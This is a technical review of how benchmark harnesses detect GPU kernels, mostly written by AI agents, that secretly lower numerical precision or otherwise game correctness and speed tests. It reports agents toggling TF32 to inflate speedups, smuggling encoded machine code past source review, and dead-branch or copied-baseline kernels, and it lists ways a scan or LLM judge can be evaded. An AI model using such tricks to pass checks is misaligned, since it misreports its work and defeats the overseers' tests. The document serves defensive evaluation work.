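The harness can't reject every kernel with a bias, because correct kernels can have one too. Shi found that a correct kernel from the Unsloth library erred in the same direction in every run. Tensor cores also cut off digits while adding, which makes their sums of positive numbers slightly too small. Shi's model of this effect puts the loss in a sum of 4,096 products below about 0.06%. Masked BF16 inputs cause a bias nearly ten times as large, so the harness can distinguish them from this effect. Masked TF32 inputs cause a bias of about 0.065%, which is too close to the worst case for a correct tensor-core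 kernel to tell the two apart.

Changing the inputs is more effective than tightening the tolerance. If the harness draws the inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, positive and negative products largely cancel, and the outputs are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 64. The rounding errors don't shrink with the outputs, and are typically 0.019 for TF32 and 0.15 for BF16. About one output in 80 falls between −1 and 1, where the old tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.02. Many of those outputs fail, so the old tolerance rejects both downgrades. This is why the sample contract for the matrix product uses inputs centered on zero.

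### Inputs that expose a narrower format

With a specially chosen input, a downgrade can lose the entire answer. Take a dot product with two terms:

(1 + 2^-12) × 1,024 − 1 × 1,024 = 0.25

FP32 can store 1 + 2^-12 exactly, so the first product is 1,024.25, and subtracting 1,024 leaves exactly 0.25. The next number above 1 is 1 + 2^-10 in TF32 and FP16, and 1 + 2^-7 in BF16, so all three formats round 1 + 2^-12 down to 1. The kernel then computes 1,024 − 1,024 and returns 0, which is a 100% error and outside any sensible tolerance. Masking gives the same result as rounding here.

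The test also passes kernels that keep full FP32 precision. All the FP32 steps are exact, so the order of addition doesn't matter and the test doesn't need a tolerance for rounding error. A kernel that emulates FP32 multiplication passes too, because it keeps the remainder of 2^-12, which contributes the 0.25 when multiplied by 1,024.

For a full-size matrix, the harness can put such pairs in different rows and fill the other positions with zeros. The harness should vary the positions and multiply the inputs by random powers of two, since a submission could detect a fixed test input.

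This test detects rounding of the inputs. A kernel can also keep its inputs intact but lose digits while adding them, which a sum of 4,096 ones reveals. An FP16 total is correct up to 2,048. Above that, neighboring FP16 numbers are 2 apart, so 2,048 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The rule for ties picks the number whose last significand bit is zero, which is 2,048. Every later addition rounds back to 2,048 in the same way, so the kernel returns half the correct answer. A BF16 total stops increasing at 256, while an FP32 total would reach 16,777,216 before it stopped.

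This only works if the kernel adds the numbers one after another. Most GPU kernels give each thread a part of the sum and then combine the parts. Sixteen parts of 256 ones each add up to exactly 4,096 in FP16. The harness can catch an FP16 kernel that sums in parts by using 4,097 ones and requiring the exact answer in an FP32 output. An FP32 kernel gets 4,097 in any order, but an FP16 total can't be 4,097 because FP16 can only store multiples of 4 between 4,096 and 8,192.

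Shah and Shrestha's verifier, a set of twelve checks based on Veit's contract classes, includes one for FP16 totals. This check gives the kernel FP16 inputs and tests whether the kernel still adds in FP32. Of the kernels to which it applied, 13.8% failed. In their calibration, the error from an FP16 total exceeded the limit only in sums of 2,048 terms or more, so a harness that tests only small shapes would miss the problem.

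Adding a few well-chosen inputs to the random ones is better than adding more random ones. Du and colleagues searched for the best combination of inputs for each problem. Two inputs chosen this way caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five random inputs. To check for overfitting, they chose inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, where two inputs still caught 94.8%. The best sets usually combined one ordinary random input with one or two aimed at a specific weakness.

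They also had a language model write test inputs to catch 1,154 faults that KernelBench's test had missed. The inputs caught 42.9% of these faults when the model was told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs, and 61.0% when it was given a description of the types of fault and the safe range of magnitudes. The rate was lower, at 57.3%, when the model was shown specific faults in the source code, probably because it wrote inputs that were too specific to those examples. The 61.0% is somewhat inflated, since that version of the test accumulated more inputs per problem. The result still suggests that a good list of ways to lose precision can help someone designing a harness catch many of these faults.

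### The reference needs more digits than the kernel

A reference in the same format as the kernel has rounding errors of its own. In Shi's example, from RMSNorm in BF16, the Liger-Kernel library returned 0.00146484 for one element of the gradient, almost exactly the 0.00146491 from an FP64 calculation. PyTorch in BF16 returned 0.0018158, which is 24% off. A harness that uses PyTorch as the reference would attribute the error to the kernel. With PyTorch's default tolerances, this kind of comparison flagged 24% of the runs of correct Liger kernels.

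In FP32 tasks, the reference may also use TF32 if that setting is on in PyTorch. Comparing the kernel's output with the reference then can't show that the kernel uses TF32. Computing the reference in FP64 avoids this problem. In *KernelMutate*, Li and colleagues note that the records of their main experiments don't establish whether TF32 was on.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes a tool that computes every reference output in FP64 on the CPU, then rounds it to the format under test. The tool compares the kernel's output with this reference, using a fixed absolute tolerance for each combination of operation and format. In a test on 24 kernels, it flagged all 9 faulty ones and passed all 15 correct ones. However, the faults were copying mistakes such as a forgotten square root, so the test is only weak evidence that the tool can detect precision downgrades. Rounding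 the reference is harmless for FP32 outputs, but it can shift an FP16 reference by up to 0.05%, as much as one rounding in the kernel itself.

Shah and Shrestha used an FP64 reference only for a kernel they wrote. To audit the 2,638 kernels from the other system, they ran each task's original PyTorch code in FP32. For tests in FP16 and BF16, they first rounded the inputs to that format and then computed the reference in FP32. An FP32 reference is accurate enough to detect a total accumulated in FP16, since FP32 errors are thousands of times smaller than FP16 errors. It is less effective for an FP32 task, because a kernel that does compute in FP32 has errors of similar size to the reference's, and the tolerance has to allow for both.

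The audit found that 62.1% of the accepted kernels broke at least one of the verifier's rules. The most common failure was returning an ordinary number where the reference returned infinity or NaN (the code for an undefined result), so this figure isn't a rate of precision cheating. The audit also holds each kernel only to the precision it declares, which is lenient toward kernels that openly reduce precision.

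### Limits calculated for each input

Even with a perfect reference, no single tolerance suits every input. Shi measured the tolerance that correct versions of the RMSNorm gradient kernel need to pass a comparison with the PyTorch reference. Ordinary random inputs needed 0.00625, but rows of numbers very close to zero needed 0.125, twenty times as much. A tolerance that never rejects a correct kernel must therefore be far too loose for most inputs.

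Developers often solve this by loosening the test. Shi searched the history of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosen tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tighten them. One of Liger's BF16 tests allows an absolute error of 10,000.

Shi's tool numoracle instead calculates a separate limit for each output. It runs the reference in FP64 on the kernel's own inputs. For each rounding in the precision plan, it works out how large the error could be and how it would affect the result. In the worst case, all the errors in a sum point the same way and the limit grows with the number of terms, n. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel and grow only with the square root of n. For a long sum, the limit is roughly

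λ × √n × u × S

where u is the unit roundoff, S is the sum of the absolute values of the terms, and λ is a safety factor. Shi sets λ so that, if the assumptions hold, a correct kernel has at most a one in a million chance of failing anywhere in its output. For a 4096 × 4096 output, λ is about 8.

The tool also has to track repeated errors. Suppose a kernel rounds 1 + 3 × 2^-9 to BF16, multiplies the rounded number by each of 4,096 ones and adds the products. The rounding error is 2^-9, and the sum contains it 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. Treating these as 4,096 independent errors would set the error limit at 1.42 and reject this correct kernel every time. numoracle traces them to the same rounding and sets the limit at 17.1.

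It then makes two checks. The error-bound check requires the difference from the FP64 result to stay within the limit. The rounding-interval check takes the range in which the result must lie before the final rounding, rounds both ends to the output format, and accepts only numbers between the rounded ends, inclusive.

For example, if the exact result is 1.9902 and the earlier steps could have shifted it by up to 0.0005, the unrounded result lies between 1.9897 and 1.9907. The neighboring BF16 numbers are 1.9844 and 1.9922. Everything in that range rounds to 1.9922, so this is the only acceptable BF16 output. A kernel that cuts off the extra bits returns 1.9844. The error of 0.0058 is within the error-bound check's limit, which is about 0.0083 here, so the output passes that check but fails the rounding-interval check.

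If the earlier steps are accurate enough, the interval check has at least about a one in four chance of rejecting each such truncated output. The chance that 100 independent outputs all pass is then less than one in a trillion.

Shi tested numoracle on 13 operations from the Liger, Unsloth and vLLM libraries, using 124 faulty versions of them. Most of the faults concerned precision, such as an extra rounding, a sum kept in lower precision or a constant stored in too few bits. numoracle caught 116 of the 124. Four fixed tolerances, including PyTorch's defaults and the limits from the libraries' own tests, each caught between 59 and 83. numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs.

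The gap between numoracle and fixed tolerances was widest for kernels that cut off bits when storing their output. In Liger, numoracle caught all 11 of these faults, while the best fixed tolerance caught 3. The error-bound check alone caught each of the 11 on at least one input. Adding the interval check raised the number of faulty runs detected from 1,670 to 1,997.

Shi tried 400 tuned configurations of fixed tolerances on the Liger kernels. Those that kept false alarms to 1% or less on every group of inputs caught at most 31 of 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50. This is strong evidence that numoracle does better because it adapts the limit to the input, rather than because the fixed tolerances were poorly tuned.

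The guarantee against false alarms has several conditions:

- Rounding errors average out to zero, whatever the earlier errors were. This fails for structured inputs such as thousands of identical numbers. A separate mode drops the assumption and uses worst-case limits, which were 2.2 to 4.4 times as wide for the more complex operations.
- Mathematical functions and tensor cores are as accurate as numoracle's model of them. The tool tests this on each new GPU, but a test on samples can't prove it.
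- Nothing overflows, and no calculation comes close to dividing by zero. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", which happened in 3.7% of the runs with unusual inputs.
- FP64 is accurate enough to calculate the reference and the limits.
- The precision plan is right. If it allows too many roundings, the tool will miss faults, and if it allows too few, it will reject honest kernels.

It was also less sensitive in FP32, because its allowance for approximate functions such as the exponential is large compared with FP32's rounding errors. It flagged 43% of the runs of faulty Liger kernels in FP32 and 85% in BF16. The overhead was moderate. Checking a Liger kernel took about 5 to 14 milliseconds, typically 83 times as long as running the kernel itself, and each reference took 10 to 29 lines of code.

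numoracle still needs good inputs. For the dot product of 4,096 numbers between 0 and 1, the formula above gives a limit of about 0.03, while rounding the inputs to TF32 causes a typical error of 0.006. So a TF32 kernel would usually pass. More generally, no check can reject an output that an honest kernel could have produced, unless it also rejects honest kernels. If all the inputs are small whole numbers, for instance, converting them to BF16 loses nothing, and the outputs contain no evidence of the downgrade.

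Numerical analysts have long used limits proportional to S for matrix products. Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS*, turn them into grades for the BLAS, the standard set of linear algebra routines. In their formulas, ε is the precision of the output format and f(n) is a factor that grows with the size of the matrix:

| Grade | Largest error allowed in one output |
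|---|---|
| A | f(n) × ε × S for that output |
| B | f(n) × ε × largest entry in the row of A × largest entry in the column of B |
| C | f(n) × ε × largest entry in all of A × largest entry in all of B |

Ordinary floating-point matrix multiplication gets an A. Fast methods such as Strassen's, which combine blocks of the matrices to reduce the number of multiplications, generally get a C because rounding errors from large entries can spread to outputs that should be small.

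How strict the grade is depends on f(n). The existing BLAS test code uses the grade A formula but sets f(n) to 1/√ε. For the two-term example above, where the right answer is 0.25, this allows an error of at least 0.5, so a TF32 kernel that returns 0 would pass.

One test by Demmel and colleagues needs no tolerance. It sets a few random rows of A and columns of B to zero. Ordinary multiplication then returns exact zeros in the same rows and columns, while Strassen's method usually leaves small rounding errors there. The grades also respond differently to scaling. Multiplying a column of A by a number and dividing the matching row of B by it changes neither the exact product nor the grade A limit. With large powers of two, this should expose conversion to FP16, because the scaled numbers soon leave FP16's range. It won't expose conversion to BF16 or TF32, which have about the same range as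 FP32.

### When correct kernels fail

Correct kernels start to fail if the test inputs are too large. The differences between correct kernels that add in different orders grow in proportion to the inputs. But if positive and negative terms cancel, the result can stay close to zero, where only the fixed absolute tolerance applies. Du and colleagues found that in a sum of 4,096 numbers with mixed signs, multiplying the inputs by 300 was enough to push a correct kernel past a tolerance of 0.01. Inputs of a single sign could be much larger, because the result grew with them and so did the relative part of the tolerance.

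Du and colleagues then tested a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs automatically. They didn't have the original code, so they reconstructed it from the description in *The Correctness Illusion*. The reconstruction used inputs ranging over six powers of ten and caught 86.2% of the faults, but it rejected correct kernels 107 times. The original raised no false alarms in its own tests. Their first attempt at reproducing *KernelBench-Verified* also rejected correct kernels, because they guessed that it multiplied its inputs by 10,000 when the real factor is 3.

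In a similar case in *KernelMutate*, the full set of tests flagged 7 of 16 kernels that were supposed to be correct. All the failures came from FP32 inputs close to overflow. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether these were real faults because they hadn't saved the outputs.

Du and colleagues found that in two of KernelBench's whole-network problems, the official FP32 reference differs from an FP64 version of itself by more than the tolerance, and in one of them by as much as 0.74. Even a kernel that really computes in FP32 can't reliably pass these problems, so you can't tell from a failure whether an agent reduced precision.

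A harness can avoid most of these false alarms by testing each input on trusted kernels first. It should run at least two correct FP32 implementations that add in different orders, compare each result with FP64, and drop any input on which any of them fails. Limits proportional to S also help because they grow with the rounding error of correct FP32 kernels, at least until the numbers overflow.

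## Reading the source code

A format rule can forbid a conversion even when the output stays accurate, so output tests can't fully enforce the rule. A reviewer can look for the conversion in the code, including in branches that no test input reaches. An agent may submit thousands of kernels, so benchmarks mostly automate this review, using anything from a word search to a language model that outputs a verdict with an explanation.

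### From word searches to tracing calls

The simplest source scan searches the submitted code for the names of lower-precision formats, such as "half", "bf16" or "tf32", without running it. The scan takes almost no compute and finds undisguised reductions in precision, because the casts (explicit conversions) in the code name the format.

But a word search doesn't show how the code uses the words it finds. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of mostly machine-written kernels and found matches in 122 entries, including 85 for FP16 and 72 for BF16. They then read 19 of these entries that had passed their other checks. In 16, the match was in a table of number types or in text for handling them. In two it was in a comment, and in one it was a setting that lets a library use TF32. Only the TF32 setting is an obvious way to lower the precision of an FP32 calculation.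 Because these 19 had passed the other checks, the remaining matches may well include more real downgrades.

Parsing removes some false matches. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, whose nodes are function definitions, calls, assignments and so on. Python's parser drops comments, and a rule can then look for a call that converts to FP16 instead of the word "FP16". Existing checkers use parsing for other purposes. *CodeChecker* runs before a kernel-writing system's output test. It requires each submission to define and launch a kernel, and forbids the submission's main function from calling PyTorch's computing functions. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a gate that rejects code overwriting the timing functions or the reference.

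Even a real call may sit in a function that the program never uses. Reachability analysis deals with this by tracing which functions refer to which others. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* gives the steps that the company Makora used when it trained GPT-5 to write kernels:

1. Parse the submission and list all the GPU kernels in it.
2. Start from the class that the harness calls and collect every name it mentions. If a name belongs to another function or class in the file, collect the names in there too, and continue until no new ones turn up.
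3. Check that at least one kernel is among the collected names. If not, the reward is 0.

Makora had seen six kinds of cheating. Some submissions called the baseline operation directly, and some defined a kernel but never called it. Others launched a kernel that only copied the baseline's result, used kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones, ignored a kernel's output, or put the kernel in a branch that never ran. Reachability analysis catches only submissions with no reachable kernel. A kernel in a dead branch passes because its name still appears there, which is one reason Makora added a language-model judge as a second step.

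None of the six is about precision, but the same analysis can help reviewers decide which casts to examine. A cast to FP16 inside a helper function is harmless if nothing refers to that function. If the function is reachable, a reviewer still has to check whether the cast runs and whether the output depends on it.

The trace only works if names are written out in the code. A Python program can instead build a function's name while it runs and look up the function by that name, or execute text as code. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of its program-improving agent AlphaEvolve, recommends rejecting any code that uses eval, exec, getattr and several similar tools. This rule also rejects legitimate programs that use them, but without it the trace can miss functions.

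KernelBench has a static checker, added through a pull request to its public code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists 15 known ways to cheat on KernelBench, and cites this checker for submissions that wrap the reference operation instead of replacing it. It cites a blog post for precision downgrades, which it marks as "partially defensible", presumably because some casts are legitimate. A static checker can find a cast to FP16, but whether the cast breaks a rule depends on the contract, so a warning makes more sense than automatic rejection unless the contract forbids all such casts. The version of KernelBench that Li and colleagues evaluated in *KernelAudit* only compared outputs, so a KernelBench score doesn't imply that anyone scanned the source.

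### What a scan can miss

A scan can miss a downgrade if the code lowers precision without using any of the names on the scan's list. This could happen in at least four ways. In each case, a reviewer can often still learn something by following the numbers from input to output.

**Bit operations.** A program can treat the 32 bits of an FP32 number as an integer and copy the top 16 into an array of 16-bit integers. The array then holds BF16 data, although the term "BF16" never appears in the code.

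A reviewer who follows the data can still see the conversion, because an integer operation takes the bits of a floating-point number and removes some of them. The reviewer should then check whether the code uses the missing bits elsewhere, as emulated precision does, or discards them, as a downgrade does. Clearing bits saves no time by itself, so the reviewer should keep following the shortened numbers until they reach a narrower array or a faster arithmetic unit.

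**Assembly in strings.** Many submissions are Python files that contain their CUDA code (the C++ dialect for NVIDIA GPUs) as one long string, which Python passes to a compiler when the program runs. A Python parser treats the kernel as a single piece of text. Any instructions in PTX, NVIDIA's assembly-like language, are in strings inside the CUDA code, so a CUDA parser doesn't parse them either. A scan that relies on parsing therefore needs a parser for each of the three languages.

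A reviewer can still check the precision of inline assembly, because PTX instructions for matrix products include the formats of their operands. Anyone who looks up the instruction can tell whether it multiplies BF16 or TF32 numbers. This is much harder if the program builds the instruction string from pieces at runtime, because the complete instruction then appears nowhere in the source.

**Library settings.** There is good evidence that agents change library settings, while hiding a downgrade through bit operations or assembly is still hypothetical. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks* describes submissions that turn TF32 on when their main function starts and off again when it ends. At least nine in ten of the Level 1 results sampled from *CUDA Agent*'s public archive fit this pattern.

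The second switch matters as much as the first. Suppose the baseline is meant to run with TF32 on, which takes 2 milliseconds instead of the 10 it takes in FP32. If a submission that only calls the same library turns TF32 off as it exits, the next baseline run takes 10 milliseconds, and the submission gets a speedup of 5 instead of 1.

A scan that includes "tf32" will find the setting, but a scan for casts and FP16 types will miss it, because the numbers are FP32 everywhere in the code. A reviewer has to trace each matrix product to the library that computes it, and then find the precision setting in force when it runs. That setting may be in a different part of the file or, like cuBLAS's environment variable for emulation, outside the submission.

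The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* handles the problem at run time, after its developers saw candidates change these settings. It records the settings and restores the required ones before it times the reference. This protects the baseline but doesn't by itself stop a submission from using TF32 during its own run, so a contract that forbids TF32 needs another check.

A submission may load code that isn't in its readable text, such as code in another file or the embedded machine code that Lin and colleagues found in *SOL-ExecBench*. The reviewer can trace the data up to the call and after it returns, but can't tell what precision the loaded code used.

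### Review by a language model

A language model can automate some of this tracing. The model, usually called a judge, typically receives the reference and the submission and returns a label with an explanation. It can process Python, CUDA and PTX in one pass, and it can detect that a reduced-precision number is used in a matrix product even if no rule describes that combination. Lin and colleagues run a judge on every submission before execution, mainly to find patterns too varied for fixed rules, such as hidden caching or unauthorized file access.

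Makora's judge was GPT-5, with a prompt that listed the known kinds of cheating. It could also answer "unknown_category" for suspicious code that didn't fit the list. This option is useful because a judge with a fixed list has to put a new trick in the wrong category or let it through. A precision downgrade doesn't match any of the six kinds Makora describes, so it would probably have to go under "unknown_category", and only if the judge flagged it as cheating. The model in training was also GPT-5, so the two may share blind spots.

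*KernelBench-Verified*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports the most detailed public test of judges on kernels. The researchers took the 453 winning kernels that had passed their hidden tests and still beat the TF32 baseline. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each read every kernel along with the reference and the measured speed and memory use, then labeled it legitimate, a speed hack, a memory hack, both kinds of hack, or uncertain. The researchers prompted them to consider, among other things, whether type conversions kept the required precision.

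| | GPT-5.5 flagged it | GPT-5.5 didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude flagged it** | 6 | 8 |
| **Claude didn't** | 34 | 405 |

The judges agreed on whether to flag 411 of the 453 kernels, or 91%. They would have agreed on about 89% if each had flagged the same number of kernels at random, because both passed most kernels. Both judges flagged only six of the 48 kernels that at least one of them flagged.

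Zhang and colleagues reviewed those six by hand and decided that two were legitimate:

| Kernel and its author | Speedup | What the judges objected to | Manual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, Kimi K2.6 | 8.3 | Pairs each prediction with the wrong target | Hack |
| Cumulative product, GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | Stops once the product reaches zero | Hack |
| Convolution and five further steps, GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | Has a loop limit of 64, the number of channels in the test | Legitimate |
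| Vision transformer, GPT-5.5 | 1.7 | Has a loop limit of 128, the vector length in the test | Legitimate |
| NetVLAD (combines image features), Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | Uses a constant in place of a computed vector length | Hack |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02 | Starts from zeros instead of random numbers | Hack |

None of the six kernels lowered precision. The cumulative product kernel comes closest, because it depends on the limited range of FP32. The test multiplies up to 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1, and after about 150 of them the product is too small for FP32 and becomes zero. The kernel fills its output with zeros in advance and stops multiplying once the product reaches zero.

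This kernel may not be a hack. Once a product is zero, multiplying it by any finite number leaves it at zero, so the kernel gives the right answer for every finite input. GPT-5.5's explanation included this point, and its only objection was that a later infinity or undefined value would change PyTorch's result. Claude's explanation was that the kernel would wrongly return zeros for inputs of 1 or more, but with those inputs the product wouldn't reach zero and the loop would continue. The two judges gave the same label, but Claude's reason was false, so anyone who uses a judge should check its explanation against the code before acting on the label.

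Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms, but it can also discard real faults. The eight kernels that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebraic shortcuts whose errors stayed within the tolerance, as they do in a precision downgrade that passes the output test. The two-judge rule would let all eight through. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 separate flags concerned undefined values and other edge cases.

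The audit provides little evidence of how well judges detect downgrades. Every kernel in it had already beaten a baseline that used TF32, so switching to TF32 wouldn't have been enough for a kernel to be included. Zhang and colleagues also didn't plant any downgrades, so they couldn't measure how many the judges would miss. A better test would give judges pairs of kernels that differ only in whether they keep the remainders, and measure both missed downgrades and false alarms.

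Developers can make repeated verdicts cheaper and more consistent by turning them into fixed rules, as *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes for its judge's high-confidence findings. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring kernel, even after all the automated checks. That is probably the best use of limited human time, because a precision downgrade matters most when the kernel containing it wins.

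### Legitimate casts and false alarms

A cast to a narrower format can be legitimate. The task may require BF16 outputs, the operation may itself be a quantization (a deliberate conversion to fewer bits), or the error rule may allow any format that stays within its limit. Any emulation that runs on BF16 units also has to convert its inputs to BF16.

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a self-improving system for writing kernels. During the system's run, its developers adopted a stricter precision rule than the one in *SOL-ExecBench*. A kernel with reduced precision counts only if it keeps the declared input and output types and passes a robustness check with new shapes and extreme or structured values. The rule explicitly permits emulating FP32 on faster units, including with BF16x9, and exempts quantization problems. Because BF16x9 and a plain BF16 product both contain casts to BF16, a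 word search can't apply such a rule, but a reviewer can by checking what happens to the remainders.

This is why Li and colleagues, in *KernelAudit*, use a match in the source only to guide further tests. A match shows that some text is present, but not that the program ran that line, that the output depended on it, or that the contract forbade it. They fail a kernel only on evidence from running it, and when they planted a deliberate downgrade, the output tests exposed it.

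*KernelAudit*'s policy protects legitimate kernels but can also let violations through. *KernelAudit* doesn't observe which precision the hardware uses, so a kernel with a suspicious cast and accurate outputs can pass even under a strict format rule. For a contract like the sample one for matrix products, it would be better to treat such a kernel as unverified until someone has traced the cast.

The system around a judge can also cause false alarms. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran a public challenge to write a fast GPU kernel for a conditional running sum, with Claude reviewing the entries for cheating. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a participant describes adding one ordinary setting that makes the compiler overlap memory reads with other work. The kernel passed the correctness tests, and Claude's written review called it legitimate and found no evidence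 of cheating. The system then flagged the entry for reward hacking anyway and kept it off the leaderboard.

The kernel's speed wasn't suspicious either. It processed about 423,000 elements a second, slightly fewer than the participant's baseline of about 430,000. Since the review contradicted the verdict, the error may have come from the step that turned the review into a verdict, not from Claude's reading of the code. This is one person's account of one case, so we can't tell from it how often such errors occur. But they are easy to look for, because a harness can compare each judge's explanation with the recorded verdict and send any contradiction to a person.

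### When to refuse unreadable code

Reading the source code is enough to establish a violation if the code converts a number to a narrower format and drops the remainder, the output depends on that number in some valid case, and the contract forbids the conversion. For example, the sample contract gives enough grounds to reject code that, on every call, casts both FP32 matrices to BF16, multiplies them and casts the result back.

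It is much harder to show that a kernel doesn't hide reduced precision than to show that it does. The reviewer needs all the code, including every branch, and has to know how each library call and setting affects the arithmetic. Even then, the source may not fully determine the precision, because the compiler chooses the final instructions. A clean scan is weaker evidence than a full review, because it shows only that certain patterns were absent.

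If a benchmark's contract has a format rule, the benchmark should reject unreadable code that could do arithmetic affecting the output. Unreadable code includes embedded machine code, files from outside the submission, and program text that the code assembles or decodes while it runs. Code that is merely difficult to read shouldn't be rejected. Inline PTX and bit operations, for example, have legitimate uses, and a reviewer can follow them if the submission includes them in full.

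The benchmark can refuse a kernel with unreadable code without proving that the agent cheated. It can give the sample contract's "unverified" verdict and let the agent resubmit the kernel in readable form. An honest agent loses little if the rule was public from the start, while an agent that relied on the hidden part has to reveal it. The case for refusal is weaker if the contract has only an error rule, because the kernel may then use any format. But the unreadable part could still contain a branch that behaves differently on inputs outside the test, so a benchmark that accepts it relies entirely on its choice of inputs.

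## Inspecting the compiled program and its library calls

A GPU can't run source code directly. A compiler first translates it into machine code, and this removes much of what makes source code hard to review. The compiler drops comments, ignores what the programmer called things, and turns inline assembly into the same instructions as ordinary code. On NVIDIA GPUs, a kernel goes through six stages, and a reviewer can check something different at each one:

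| Stage | What a reviewer can examine | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The text of the submission | The compiler's choices, and any code that isn't in the text |
| PTX | Assembly-like instructions that name their number formats | The final instructions |
| Machine code, in a file called a cubin | The final instructions in every branch | Whether the program will load this file or another one |
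| Loading: the GPU driver loads the machine code as a module | All the machine code that the program could run | Which kernels it starts |
| Launch: the program starts a kernel | The name of every kernel, including those from libraries | Which instructions run inside it |
| Execution | How many instructions of each type ran | What happens on other inputs |

### What the machine code shows

NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026) documents two disassemblers, which turn machine code back into readable instructions. The first, cuobjdump, can extract machine code from an ordinary executable or library. The second, nvdisasm, accepts only cubin files, but it also maps the branches and can show the source line for each instruction if the compiler saved that information.

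One example in the manual is a kernel that adds two FP32 arrays. Its PTX contains the instruction add.f32, which becomes FADD in the machine code. Writing add.f32 as inline assembly would normally produce FADD too.

The same applies to multiplication. These simplified listings show the main steps of a matrix product, first in FP32 on the ordinary units and then in BF16 on the tensor cores:

```
FP32
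LDG.E  R2, [R6.64]                    load a 4-byte number from matrix A
LDG.E  R3, [R8.64]                    load a 4-byte number from matrix B
FFMA   R0, R2, R3, R0                 R0 = R2 × R3 + R0, all in FP32

BF16
F2FP.BF16.PACK_AB    R8, R17, R16     round two FP32 numbers to BF16, pack them into R8
HMMA.16816.F32.BF16  R4, R8, R12, R4  multiply a 16 × 16 block by a 16 × 8 block,
                                      add the result to the FP32 totals starting at R4
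```

R0, R2 and so on are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. In the last instruction, "16816" gives the block sizes, "F32" is the format of the totals and "BF16" is the format of the inputs. The totals are in FP32, so the output has the right type, but the two instructions together show that the kernel rounded its inputs to BF16. Both instructions would look the same even if the programmer had named the function "exact_fp32_product" or built the PTX instruction from pieces of text.

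NVIDIA lists the opcodes (instruction names) for each generation of GPU. These matter most for precision:

| Opcode | Operation |
|---|---|
| FADD, FMUL, FFMA | FP32 addition, multiplication, and both in one step |
| HADD2, HMUL2, HFMA2 | The same in FP16 |
| HMMA | Matrix product on the tensor cores |
| HGMMA | Matrix product shared by a larger group of threads, from the Hopper generation (such as the H100) |
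| QGMMA | The same with FP8 inputs, also from Hopper |
| IMMA, IGMMA | Matrix products of integers |

An automatic scan has to check the suffixes as well as the opcodes, because HMMA can multiply FP16, BF16 or TF32 numbers. It also needs a separate list of instructions for each GPU generation, because a scan written for the A100 that searches only for HMMA would miss HGMMA on an H100.

Some matches are harmless. NVIDIA's compiler sometimes uses an FP16 instruction to put a constant into a register, so a single HFMA2 in an FP32 kernel is weak evidence of reduced precision. An HMMA inside the main loop is much stronger evidence, though the kernel may never execute it.

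A scan for low-precision arithmetic can also miss a downgrade. A kernel might store its intermediate results in BF16 to save memory traffic but do all its arithmetic in FP32, so every multiplication is an FFMA. The downgrade then appears only as conversions or bit operations just before the kernel writes to memory. Bit operations are also common in code that calculates memory addresses, so the reviewer has to trace the values from one instruction to the next to tell which operations reduce precision.

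The safest approach is to disassemble the code that the driver loaded during the test, because an executable can contain several compiled versions of the same code. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an executable contains four cubins because it has two pieces of code, each compiled for two types of GPU. An executable can also contain PTX, which the driver compiles when the program starts on a GPU that has no matching cubin.

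### Machine code carried as text

Lin and colleagues saw submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* that bypassed source review by carrying precompiled machine code as encoded text and loading it at run time. They don't say what the hidden code computed, so this is evidence that submissions conceal code, but not that they use this method to conceal lower precision.

The *SOL-ExecBench* harness already compiles every submission itself. That isn't enough, because a compiler treats the encoded text as ordinary data and copies it into the program unchanged. A harness needs three measures together:

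1. **Build from source.** The agent submits only source code. The harness compiles it with a fixed compiler and fixed options, and stores a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of each cubin.
2. **Forbid other loading.** The program may not load machine code from text, from downloaded files or from libraries that aren't on an approved list.
3. **Record every module.** During the test, the harness logs each module that the driver loads and compares its fingerprint with those from the build and the approved libraries.

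The third measure catches what gets past the other two. A submission has to give the driver its machine code in a form that the GPU can run, however well it hides that code in the source. CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for profiling tools, can notify the harness each time the driver loads code and supply the machine code, which a reviewer can then disassemble.

Some honest submissions load modules that weren't in the original build. For example, Triton, a Python-based language for writing kernels, normally compiles a kernel the first time it runs. The harness can let Triton compile everything in a trial run, add the resulting modules' fingerprints to the list, and reject any new module afterward. A new input shape may trigger another compilation, so the trial run has to cover all the test shapes. The log should also cover the timed runs, since a log of the correctness test alone would miss a module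 that loads only during timing.

If an unknown module appears, the "unverified" verdict from the sample contract is appropriate, because the module may come from a library that the benchmark's owner forgot to approve.

### Library calls that can run at several precisions

Disassembling the agent's own kernels doesn't help if a library does the work. In cuBLAS, the same function can multiply the same FP32 matrices in several ways, depending on a setting called the compute type. NVIDIA's manual lists these for FP32 inputs and outputs:

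| Compute type | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 32F (the default) | At least FP32 throughout |
| 32F_PEDANTIC | FP32 throughout, without certain algorithmic shortcuts |
| 32F_FAST_TF32 | May use TF32 |
| 32F_FAST_16F | May convert the inputs to FP16 |
| 32F_FAST_16BF | May convert the inputs to BF16 |
| 32F_EMULATED_16BFX9 | May emulate FP32 with nine BF16 products |

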